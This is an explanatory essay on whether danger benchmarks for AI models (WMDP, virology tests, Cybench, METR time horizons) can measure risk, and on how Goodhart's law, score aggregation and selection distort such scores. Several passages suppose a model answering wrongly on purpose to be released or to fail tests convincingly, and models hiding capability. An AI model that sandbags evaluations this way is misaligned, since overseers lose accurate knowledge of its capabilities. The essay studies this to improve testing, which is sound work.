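# Can one benchmark measure how dangerous an AI model is, and what happens when the score becomes a target?

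## What a danger benchmark is and how its score is used

A danger benchmark is a fixed set of tasks whose score people read as a sign of how much harm an AI model could do or help someone do. The tasks might be exam questions about viruses, computer systems to break into, or long programming jobs. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes run some of their own. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that restrict what users can get out of the model, such as refusal training, filters and access limits.

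A developer preparing to release a model has a handful of scores to consider, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with two models that anyone could download. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model OpenAI tested beat the human average of 40% on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with PhDs. So these models appear better or worse than trained people at troubleshooting biology depending on the test, and neither test involved anyone trying to cause harm.

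### The basic terms

A capability is something a model can do when someone sets it up properly, such as finding the bug in a login page. Most capabilities are harmless or useful. A capability is dangerous when it brings some actor, or the model itself, materially closer to causing severe harm, which depends on what other obstacles remain. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares this to a ladder. An actor already has some rungs, such as money, training or a laboratory, and a model may add others. A model that can explain uranium enrichment adds a rung for everyone who asks, but a lone amateur would still lack centrifuges and be almost no closer to a bomb. A state that already has reactors and engineers could gain more from the same explanation.

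*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and the ability of a model to copy itself out of its developer's control. It also distinguishes what a model can do from its propensity, or tendency to use its capabilities harmfully. The tests below measure only what a model can do.

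Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. For biological weapons, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) breaks risk down into the number of people with the skills, their intent and the severity of what they could release. A test of the model covers only part of this. Suppose one developer offers a model with expert virology skills only to vetted researchers, while another lets anyone download an equally skilled model. The two models would get the same score despite posing very different risks.

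Testers can't ask volunteers to make a pandemic virus to find out whether a model helps, so they use a proxy, something they measure in place of what they want to know, such as a biology quiz. A test's construct validity is how well it measures what it claims to measure, so it depends on the claim. The same quiz could measure textbook knowledge well but laboratory skill poorly.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires added precautions. If a company sets its threshold at "meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon", for example, it still has to decide which score on which test meets that description. According to AI Frontiers, companies have begun to set these thresholds too high, so that a working virologist, who has the skills to do damage, would be rated "not concerning enough".

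### Four tests and their scoring

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the most exam-like of the four. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) assembled multiple-choice questions from academics and consultants at a cost of more than $200,000. The conference version reports 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, while another version reports 4,157. The researchers deliberately left out the most dangerous material. The questions cover knowledge that precedes it, is closely related to it or is one component of it. For example, they include general methods for reconstructing viruses but no recipe for smallpox.

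Each question has four options, labeled A to D. Testers count the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, and report the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 25%, so raw scores overstate how many questions a model can answer without guessing. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Zephyr-7B, a small open model that Li and colleagues tested, scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity. Under this assumption, it could answer about 54% of the biology questions and 24% of the cybersecurity questions without guessing.

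Li and colleagues also checked their proxy. They had removed 122 biology questions from the set as too sensitive to publish, and they tested two models on them. Both models did about as well on these private questions as on the public ones. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions predict scores on more hazardous ones, but it provides little evidence about laboratory work.

The Virology Capabilities Test is meant to be closer to laboratory work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety developed it with 57 virologists. AI Frontiers describes it as 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, about practical problems that come up in virology experiments. Contributors based many of the questions on problems from their own work and tried to write questions that a web search would not answer. The score is again a percentage, which testers usually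 compare with the score of human experts.

Percentages from this test need care because developers run different versions of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the full test at 279 questions, leaves out the 172 that need images, and gives an expert score of 21.1% on the rest. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a text-only subset of 101. The same percentage also means different things on this test and on WMDP, where random guessing would score higher than 21.1%. The Beam report states that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge of virology, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

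Hacking tests have the advantage that the model can actually hack a system, inside a closed-off network. The standard format is the capture-the-flag challenge, borrowed from competitions among security specialists, in which the contestant must break into a system and retrieve a secret string of text, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions. On each challenge, a model scores 1 if it submits the right flag and 0 otherwise. Difficulty is measured by how long the first human team took to solve the challenge, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

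Scoring each challenge only 1 or 0 loses information, so Zhang and colleagues also split each one into stages with a question at each. In one challenge, the model has to name the file that leaks a password, then the file with the faulty login check, then the faulty operator and the kind of input that defeats it, and finally produce the flag. GPT-4o named the wrong file at the second stage and still got the flag. It earned four fifths by the share of stages solved and full marks by the flag alone, with the stages as guidance, and both scores are reasonable.

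Single challenges don't test whether a model can combine many steps into a full attack. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Results on this test can also be counted in two ways, as full takeovers or as steps completed. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, but a reader who sees only the averages might think the two models are fairly close.

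The last of the four tests gives its result as a length of time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They had skilled professionals do most of the tasks against the clock. The tasks ran from picking the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds), through fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), to making a piece of financial software run far faster (8 hours). Each model then tried the same tasks about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

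$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

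With that slope, a model whose horizon is two hours would still have roughly a one-in-eight chance at a 20-hour task. Someone worried about harm might care more about that small chance than about the two-hour horizon, since an attacker can often try again. But retrying only helps on some tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

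The horizon measures danger only indirectly. METR's tasks are mostly ordinary software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, chosen on the reasoning that a model would need to work for long stretches without help to do something like spread copies of itself outside human control. The horizon also depends on human completion times, which are mostly estimates for the longest tasks. METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. Even where the times are sound, equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than a jump from 30 minutes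 to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Developers have mostly used these tests to rule danger out. Lawrence Chan of METR said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that labs implicitly rely on low scores to justify safety. The reasoning is that a model that cannot pass a biology quiz is very unlikely to be able to guide someone through building a weapon. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a model with a low score on WMDP "likely" lacks the knowledge it would need to help.

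The argument is sound if the tested skill is necessary for the harm and the model really lacks it. Either condition can fail. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, a hired helper or another AI system can sometimes supply a missing capability. A trained virologist who wants help with data analysis does not need the model to know any virology.

Whether a test can show that the model lacks the skill depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its abilities with prompts, tools, computing power and extra training. METR, for instance, first tries a model on a small practice set of tasks, chooses a scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) and fixes failures unrelated to ability before running the real test. The choice of scaffold affects models differently. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their default set-up with one that had a fuller terminal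 or web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved and GPT-4o got worse. METR ran one set of tasks on two software platforms and got horizons of 94 and 78 minutes for the same model, OpenAI's o3. On its larger suite the gap nearly disappeared (116 against 119 minutes), so some of the original difference was probably due to the particular tasks or to luck.

A score is therefore a lower bound on the capability it measures, because the model might have done more with better help. Weak testing produces a low score even for a strong model, and a developer who wants to release the model has no obvious reason to test harder. Even a good test result goes out of date. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, and it took over the 32-step network in 6 of 10 attempts. A score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine, since a model that finds the answers online or exploits a fault in the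 marking can score above its ability. This is why OpenAI blocked certain websites during its virology test and METR has people review suspicious runs.

A high score on a danger benchmark does not prove that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high WMDP score is "not necessarily unsafe", because it may be unable to put its knowledge together in the order that a weapon requires. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. To show that a model is dangerous, one would want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A test that only the model takes cannot measure this.

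But scores have risen, and a test can stop being useful for ruling out danger well before it is saturated. Saturation means that leading models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight biology tests and found that several performed at or above expert level on WMDP's biology section. The time horizon has no maximum in principle, but the suite has too few hard tasks, and METR now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

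When a model scores high, its developer can no longer cite a low score as evidence of safety, but the high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. Developers can also compare their model with others. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* places its model roughly level with human experts on virology and at or below other openly available models. This suggests that releasing one more such model adds little danger, which is a fair point about that release, but as models improve, every developer can make the same point in turn.

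### Three questions about a single number

There are good reasons to want a single number. Kwa and colleagues argue that separate benchmarks saturate quickly and give no common scale for comparing a 2019 model with a 2025 one. Developers who have promised to tie precautions to capabilities also need some way to measure those capabilities. Whether one benchmark can measure how dangerous a model is depends on three questions, which may well have different answers.

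One score could rank models by danger if the relevant skills rose and fell together, so that a model better at virology was also better at hacking. There is some sign of this within METR's suite, where Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. But nearly all of those are computer tasks, and skill at virology may not rise and fall with skill at them.

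Revealing a model's worst capability requires more from a score than ranking models does. A model with middling results on eight of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues list, and an extraordinary result on the ninth, could have an unremarkable average and still be the one to worry about.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it as a target, and danger scores became targets early. Li and colleagues designed WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to serve as a benchmark for unlearning, altering a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. A developer can lower such a score by making the model less able to help with a weapon, or by making it only worse at the test. Shevlane and colleagues had already warned in 2023 against "superficial changes to how the model scores".

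## What theory says about one score and about optimising it

### Means and maxima

An index that combines several tests is usually an average, so it can hide a model's most dangerous capability, which is a maximum over hazards. Suppose model A scores 30, 30 and 90 on tests of three hazards, and model B scores 55 on each. B has the higher mean (55 to 50) even though A has the higher maximum (90 to 55). If a model that scores 90 can give real help towards a catastrophe and one that scores 55 can't, a regulator who ranks the models by their mean will take precautions against the wrong one.

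The mean isn't a silly choice, though. Expected harm adds up across hazards, so if the harm from each hazard grew in proportion to its score, the mean would give the right ranking. But harm probably doesn't grow like that. Someone who gets help with a third of the steps towards a weapon still has no weapon. If harm grew with the square of the score, A would come out ahead, by 9,900 to 9,075. More generally, one can raise each score to a power p, average the results and take the p-th root:

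$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + x_3^p}{3}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the mean, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. A overtakes B as p rises past about 1.7. The right ranking therefore depends on how steeply harm rises with ability, which the scores don't measure.

Which model is more dangerous also depends on how the harm comes about. If the three scores were percentage chances of completing three successive steps of a single attack, the chances would multiply, and B would finish the attack about 17% of the time, against 8% for A. A model's weak spots matter most when the harm requires a chain of steps, whereas its strongest ability matters most when the hazards are separate.

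Taking the maximum only makes sense if the tests share a scale, and they don't. Human experts score far lower on the Virology Capabilities Test than on WMDP, so a 55 on the virology test may be more alarming than a 90 on WMDP. Noise also inflates the maximum. If nine tests each have a typical error of 5 points, a model whose true level is 55 on all nine would show a maximum of about 62.

Another option is to keep the average but give worse hazards more weight. Let the hazard on which A scored 90 have weight w, and let the other two share the rest equally. A's index is then 30 + 60w, which exceeds B's 55 when w is above about 42%, meaning that hazard counts more than about 1.43 times as much as each of the others. Suppose that hazard is help with a pandemic virus, and the others are help with fraud and help with breaking into company networks. Choosing the weights then requires comparing deaths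 with stolen money, and a small chance of a million deaths with a near-certainty of lesser harm. These are value judgements that further testing cannot settle. Using equal weights is also a value judgement, and so is using the plain maximum, since it ranks a 90 in fraud above an 80 in virology.

Even perfect weights would leave a score covering only one part of risk. As a rough sketch, the expected yearly harm from one hazard is

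$$R = N \times P(c, g) \times S$$

where N is the number of actors who try, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds given the model's capability c and the safeguards g, and S is the severity. A danger benchmark estimates c. If a thousand people try each year and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, one success a year is to be expected. If access rules cut the thousand to ten, that drops to one success a century, with no change in the score.

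In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reach a similar view from a survey of 373 studies. They recommend reporting a model's capability, its behaviour under attack and its developer's disclosures separately rather than as one safety score. Their audit of ten models is exploratory, so it is more an illustration of this advice than evidence for it.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The discussion so far assumes that nobody is trying to change the score. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's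 law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Strathern. The later wording drops Goodhart's "tend to" and so reads like a certainty, and neither version explains how the failure happens.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The simplest, called regressional, arises because any imperfect measure contains some error, so selecting extreme scores also selects extreme errors. If a developer tests 100 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and releases the one with the lowest virology score, that checkpoint is probably less dangerous than average, but its low score is probably also partly due to luck.

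Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes scores to extremes where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which can read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Multiple-choice danger tests have a similar limit. If a model's score on a four-option quiz falls from 70% to 30%, it has probably lost knowledge. But guessing would score about 25%, so a model whose score keeps falling to 5% must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

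In the causal variant, someone changes the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A teacher can alter recorded grades without teaching students anything. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to refuse multiple-choice questions about viruses lowers its score without removing its knowledge. The problem is less obvious when the measure and the goal merely share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies training against an imperfect reward, gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long, but training a model to write longer answers will not make it more informative. Likewise, even if the most dangerous models tended to write the longest answers, training a model to be brief would not make it safer.

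Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. If a law exempts models that score below 50%, a developer can test with weak prompts to get the exemption, and a model could answer wrongly on purpose to get released. Manheim and Garrabrant link this variant to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. They also retell the possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras.

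A change in a score isn't enough to identify which of these mechanisms produced it. Ulurmak and Kurban call the four variants "candidate analogues, not diagnoses", and want separate evidence of the mechanism before anyone applies a label. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For example, a longer quiz reduces noise but doesn't stop a model from failing on purpose.

### How much a selected score exaggerates

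The regressional case is simple enough to work through. Let a checkpoint's score M be its danger D plus an error e. Suppose that D and e are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1, so that the unit is one standard deviation of danger. The variance of the score is then 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest-scoring checkpoint lies about 3.5 units below the mean score. How much of that is real? For normal variables, with m measured from the mean,

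$$E[D \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\, m$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the chosen checkpoint is about 1.8 units less dangerous than average, and the other 1.8 units are due to luck.

Selection still helped. The truly least dangerous checkpoint would lie about 2.5 units below the mean, so the developer got roughly 70% of the possible reduction. Taking the score at face value would be a mistake, however. If the developer had promised to release only a model at least 3 units below the mean, the chosen checkpoint would seem to qualify comfortably, but its expected danger would be well above that limit.

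This variant also has the easiest fix. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule, which here means halving the score's distance from the mean. Another fix is to retest the chosen checkpoint on new questions. The luck in its first score would not carry over, so the new score would average about 1.8 units below the mean.

Another remedy is to combine several tests of the same danger. If the developer averaged four such tests, each with an independent error of variance 1, the error variance would fall to a quarter and the selected checkpoint would be about 2.2 units less dangerous than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for much the same reason. So an average over tests of one hazard can be better than any single test, even though an average across hazards can hide the worst one. This only works if the tests' errors are independent, and four multiple-choice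 quizzes that all miss practical laboratory skill would mostly err together.

### When the errors are extreme

The reassuring part of that calculation relies on normally distributed errors, which are almost never very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. They assume that people push the measure up to improve some goal. For a danger score that developers push down, the signs are reversed. The goal is low danger, and the errors to worry about are those that make a dangerous model look safe.

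Their main cases are these, with the goal and the error independent in all but the last:

| Goal and error | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps improving, though the score gradually stops telling the selected candidates apart |
| Goal within a fixed range, exponential error | Improves for a while, then stays level |
| Goal within a fixed range, power-law error | Improves, then falls back to where it was without selection |
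| Both power-law, with a thinner tail for the error | Keeps improving, and the measure becomes nearly perfect |
| Error with a thicker tail where the goal is worse | Can get worse without limit |

The exponential and power-law rows differ because of how far a large error tends to overshoot. Among candidates that score above a very high threshold, the poor ones needed larger errors than the good ones to reach it. With exponential errors, the expected overshoot is the same for every candidate, so above the threshold the score is unrelated to quality. With power-law errors, the expected overshoot grows with the size of the error needed, so the poor candidates tend to get the higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the exponential outcome weak Goodhart, because further selection is useless, and the power-law outcome strong Goodhart, because further selection does harm.

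Something like this can happen in a danger test even without an exact power law. Suppose that in 2% of tests, the software connecting the model to its tools breaks down and the model fails nearly everything. Among 100 checkpoints, there is an 87% chance of at least one such breakdown. A developer who picks the lowest score will then pick a checkpoint whose test broke. That checkpoint will be of roughly average danger, so the selection will have achieved nothing. If the checkpoints that fail everything are instead the most capable ones, failing on purpose, the developer will pick one of the most dangerous of the hundred. The last row of the table covers this case, where the error depends on the goal.

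Majka and El-Mhamdi study such dependence directly. They also define the outcomes by what happens to the goal itself, so "strong" in their paper means that the goal goes to its minimum, a harsher condition than the negative correlation of El-Mhamdi and Hoang. When goal and error are normal but related, with variances a and b and covariance c, they find that the expected goal among very high scorers grows like

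$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

where m is now the bar that the score has to clear. They call this outcome benign, since the goal keeps improving even as its correlation with the measure fades.

They prove it for the case where the goal varies more than the error (a > b), and that condition matters for danger tests. The fraction is a regression slope, and when the error varies more, it can turn negative even with thin tails. This happens if the error falls faster than the danger rises. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the error falls by 1.5 units on average for each extra unit of danger, perhaps because more capable models hide more. The slope is then −0.25, so a checkpoint 4 units below the mean in score is on average 1 unit above the mean in danger.

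In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small. Selection drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one might expect from the independent cases. So knowing how thick the tail is isn't enough, because how the error relates to the goal can matter more.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how strictly a developer can select on a measure with thick-tailed errors. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, choosing less than about the top half can backfire. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require 0.99995. They also simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction,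 but the version that did best on it scored only 986 for real satisfaction, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They acknowledge that such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

There are two reasons for more optimism. In one of their cases, where both the goal and the error follow power laws, the harm appeared only once selection was as strict as picking about one candidate in four million. Picking one of 100 checkpoints is far less strict than that, although training a model directly against the score searches much harder than picking a checkpoint does. Percentage scores also stop at 0 and 100, so results about infinitely strict selection apply to them only loosely.

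Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, arguing that strong Goodhart is "plausibly" the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, because the favourable cases need narrow conditions and nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Nobody should assume a thin tail, but their conclusion about the default rests on a judgement about which errors are typical, and Majka and El-Mhamdi list measuring tails in real applications as future work. Testers can at least check the transcripts behind suspiciously low scores. A broken tool or a string of refusals is often easy to spot there, but a model that fails convincingly is much harder to catch.

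### An exact number can also mislead

The problems above all come from error in the measure, but a result from finance shows that a single risk number can cause trouble even when it is exact and nobody cheats. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio has only a stated probability of exceeding over a stated period, such as a 5% chance over three months. In 1998 banking regulators began to let large banks use it to set the capital they hold against market losses.

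Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out what a rational investor would do under such a limit. Their investor dislikes risk and maximises expected utility from wealth at a final date. The only constraint, which applies once, at that date, is

$$P(W \ge \text{floor}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

so the chance of ending below the floor may be at most α. Markets are complete, which means that the investor can buy insurance against each possible state of the world separately and at a known price.

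Under the investor's best plan, he behaves in good states much as he would without the limit. In moderately bad states he insures himself so that his wealth ends exactly at the floor. In the very worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, he buys no insurance, because it is most expensive there and the constraint allows him to fall below the floor with that probability, by any amount. Paying for insurance in the moderately bad states also leaves him with less in the worst ones, so he loses more there than an investor with no limit. Basak and Shapiro proved that the expected size of these losses is larger under the further assumptions of constant relative risk aversion, a constant interest rate and a constant price of risk.

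In the cases that Basak and Shapiro calculated, a value-at-risk limit made losses in the worst states only 1% to 10% larger than they were with no limit. But those losses were often two to ten times as large as under an alternative rule that caps expected losses, and so penalises the size of a loss as well as its probability. The limit therefore did modest harm, and its main failing was that it gave much less protection than the alternative rule.

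*Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* disputes this result, arguing that models of this kind are either static or dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the investor may later have reason to abandon the plan. In its own dynamically consistent model, the concerns about value at risk no longer apply. Basak and Shapiro report that their main pattern still holds when the constraint applies repeatedly. The dispute is at least partly about how a limit works over time, and most danger tests before release are closer to a single check.

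The parallel with AI developers holds when a rule counts failures but ignores their severity. Suppose a developer must keep a model from giving harmful help on more than 1% of test requests. The easiest way to comply is to fix the model's responses to the common, easy requests and leave the hardest 1% alone. If those are also the requests that could lead to mass deaths, the developer has complied but the worst danger remains. The effort spent on complying also can't go to other work. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a similar but more general result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which omitting some of what people care about from an AI system's objective can be catastrophic once the system uses its resources optimally.

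The parallel fails in other respects. Basak and Shapiro's investor knows the probability of every state and the price of insuring against it, while a developer doesn't know which request will lead to a disaster. The investor can also buy protection for each state separately, but safety work is harder to divide. Training a model to refuse requests about one kind of weapon may make it refuse requests about others, so work on the measured hazards can also help with the unmeasured ones. The developer's case is better than the investor's in that respect, but worse in that most of the harm from a misused model would fall on strangers, whereas the investor bears all his own losses. The remedy of capping expected losses is also harder to apply to AI. It is straightforward when every loss is in money, but for AI harms it requires the same contested severity weights as the index did.

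### When gaming costs more than improving

None of this shows that every target loses its meaning. Someone who has to bring a score down will use the cheapest means available, and if gaming the test costs more than making the model safer, the score should go on tracking safety. Suppose a developer must lower a score by s points, and combines x points of real improvement with y points of gaming. If both get harder the more one does of them, with total costs rx²/2 and ky²/2, the cheapest mix satisfies

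$$x = \frac{k}{r + k}\, s$$

Three quarters of the fall in the score is real when gaming is three times as hard as improvement (k = 3r), but only about 9% is real when gaming is a tenth as hard as improvement. A tester can therefore keep a target informative by making gaming hard (a large k), for example by keeping the questions secret, changing them often, or having outsiders run the tests.

This is a good defence of ordinary benchmarks, and the table's fourth row supports it, since a measure whose errors stay small compared with real differences remains excellent however hard people optimise it. It is a weaker defence of danger benchmarks. When developers want a high score, gaming can be difficult, because a model that retrieves the flag in a well-built hacking challenge has really broken in. When they want a low score, the model only has to fail, which takes little effort. Removing the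 dangerous knowledge can make the model less useful, since much of the biology that would help an attacker also helps a medical student. Developers who use unlearning face this choice between removing the knowledge and only teaching the model to fail. A tester can make this kind of gaming harder by putting more effort into elicitation before accepting a low score, because a model that has only learned to fail the quiz would then have to keep failing while someone works to make it succeed.

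## Do different capabilities rise together across models?

The choice between a mean and a maximum would hardly matter if the same model were always best at every hazard. Real models come closer to this than one might expect.

### One factor behind many tests

Suppose a researcher has a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and has rescaled the columns so that they all have the same spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of those columns that spreads the models out as much as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to one, since otherwise larger weights would always increase the spread). It gives each model a single number that preserves as much of the differences in the table as possible. This component would explain 100% of the variance if every benchmark gave the models the same rescaled scores, and about a twelfth if there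 were twelve uncorrelated benchmarks.

When k benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, that had scores on the same twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of 81%. This is only approximate because the correlations weren't all equal, but it is close to the 79.4% Zhu measured.

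Other recent studies found similar shares. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), the first factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), it explained 80% across 14 models and 950 measures, versus 9% in a comparison that removed any real link between the measures. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models, although two of its five benchmarks test mathematics, which probably raised the figure. The same paper puts the general factor's share in human intelligence tests at 40% to 60%.

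A strong first factor can help with prediction. According to Zhu, Ruan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few principal components of a score table could predict how models would perform on other tasks, including agent tasks, which a model carries out over many steps with tools. A developer could then estimate the result of an expensive test from several cheap ones.

The research organisation Epoch AI goes further and gives each model one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how such a scale can work, using a mathematics index that Epoch built for comparison with the main one. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

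$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that have never taken the same test can still get comparable abilities, as long as other models link the tests. But each model has only one θ. A model that is brilliant at algebra and hopeless at geometry gets a middling θ, and the formula treats the mismatch as error. A scale like this assumes that one factor is enough, so the scale's existence isn't evidence for it.

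Scores on tests that developers present as evidence of safety often track general capability too, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). A developer can therefore present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, a problem that Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing" in 2024. To check a safety test for this, researchers can compute a general capability score for each model and correlate it with the safety score.

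If scores on a danger benchmark such as WMDP mostly rise with general ability, a general index should predict them well, which supports using a single number. But a high WMDP score would then add little to what people already knew about the model. A score far above or below what the model's general ability predicted would be more informative, because something specific to hazardous knowledge would have to explain the gap.

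Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly propose using these correlations to forecast the uplift of a minor new version. They would fit a regression on older models that predicts uplift from several public benchmarks, each with its own weight. Testers would then run trials with people as spot checks and whenever the forecast passed a set limit. This saves money when new models resemble their predecessors, but it gives no reason to trust the forecast for a model that differs from them.

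### What release dates explain

Scores on two benchmarks can correlate across language models because newer models tend to do better on both. Similarly, vocabulary and long-jump scores would correlate strongly among children aged four to fourteen, because older children do better at both, but much more weakly among ten-year-olds. Zhu found that a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. After adjusting every benchmark for date, the factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

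The general factor does reflect real progress. Newer models are better at most things, as Zhu points out, and adjusting for release date removes that progress along with any effect of the date itself. But a regulator usually has to compare models released at about the same time. For that purpose, a number that mainly distinguishes 2026 models from 2024 models is less useful than you might expect from its 79%.

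The number of factors beyond the first depends on the method. Zhu cites one study that found three factors in 29 models and another that found eight in 60. Zhu's own rule kept only one. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, the remaining fifth of the variance was too large to be measurement error, but it was spread over many small components. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that principal components do not account separately for variance specific to one benchmark. In a danger test, that variance could reflect the hazard the test is meant to find.

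In a more practical test, Zhu hid one benchmark of paid or agentic work at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. The plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this to 81%, so a single number left out only a little useful information. Even that gain depended on the statistical method. Methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, did better with a single number than with three factors.

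Predictions from the plain average were typically off by 0.47 standard deviations. If errors are roughly normal, about one model in forty would score more than 0.9 standard deviations above its prediction. That risk is acceptable when choosing an office assistant, but more worrying when the underestimated model can help with a pandemic virus. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks measured dangerous capabilities, so the error for virology could be larger or smaller.

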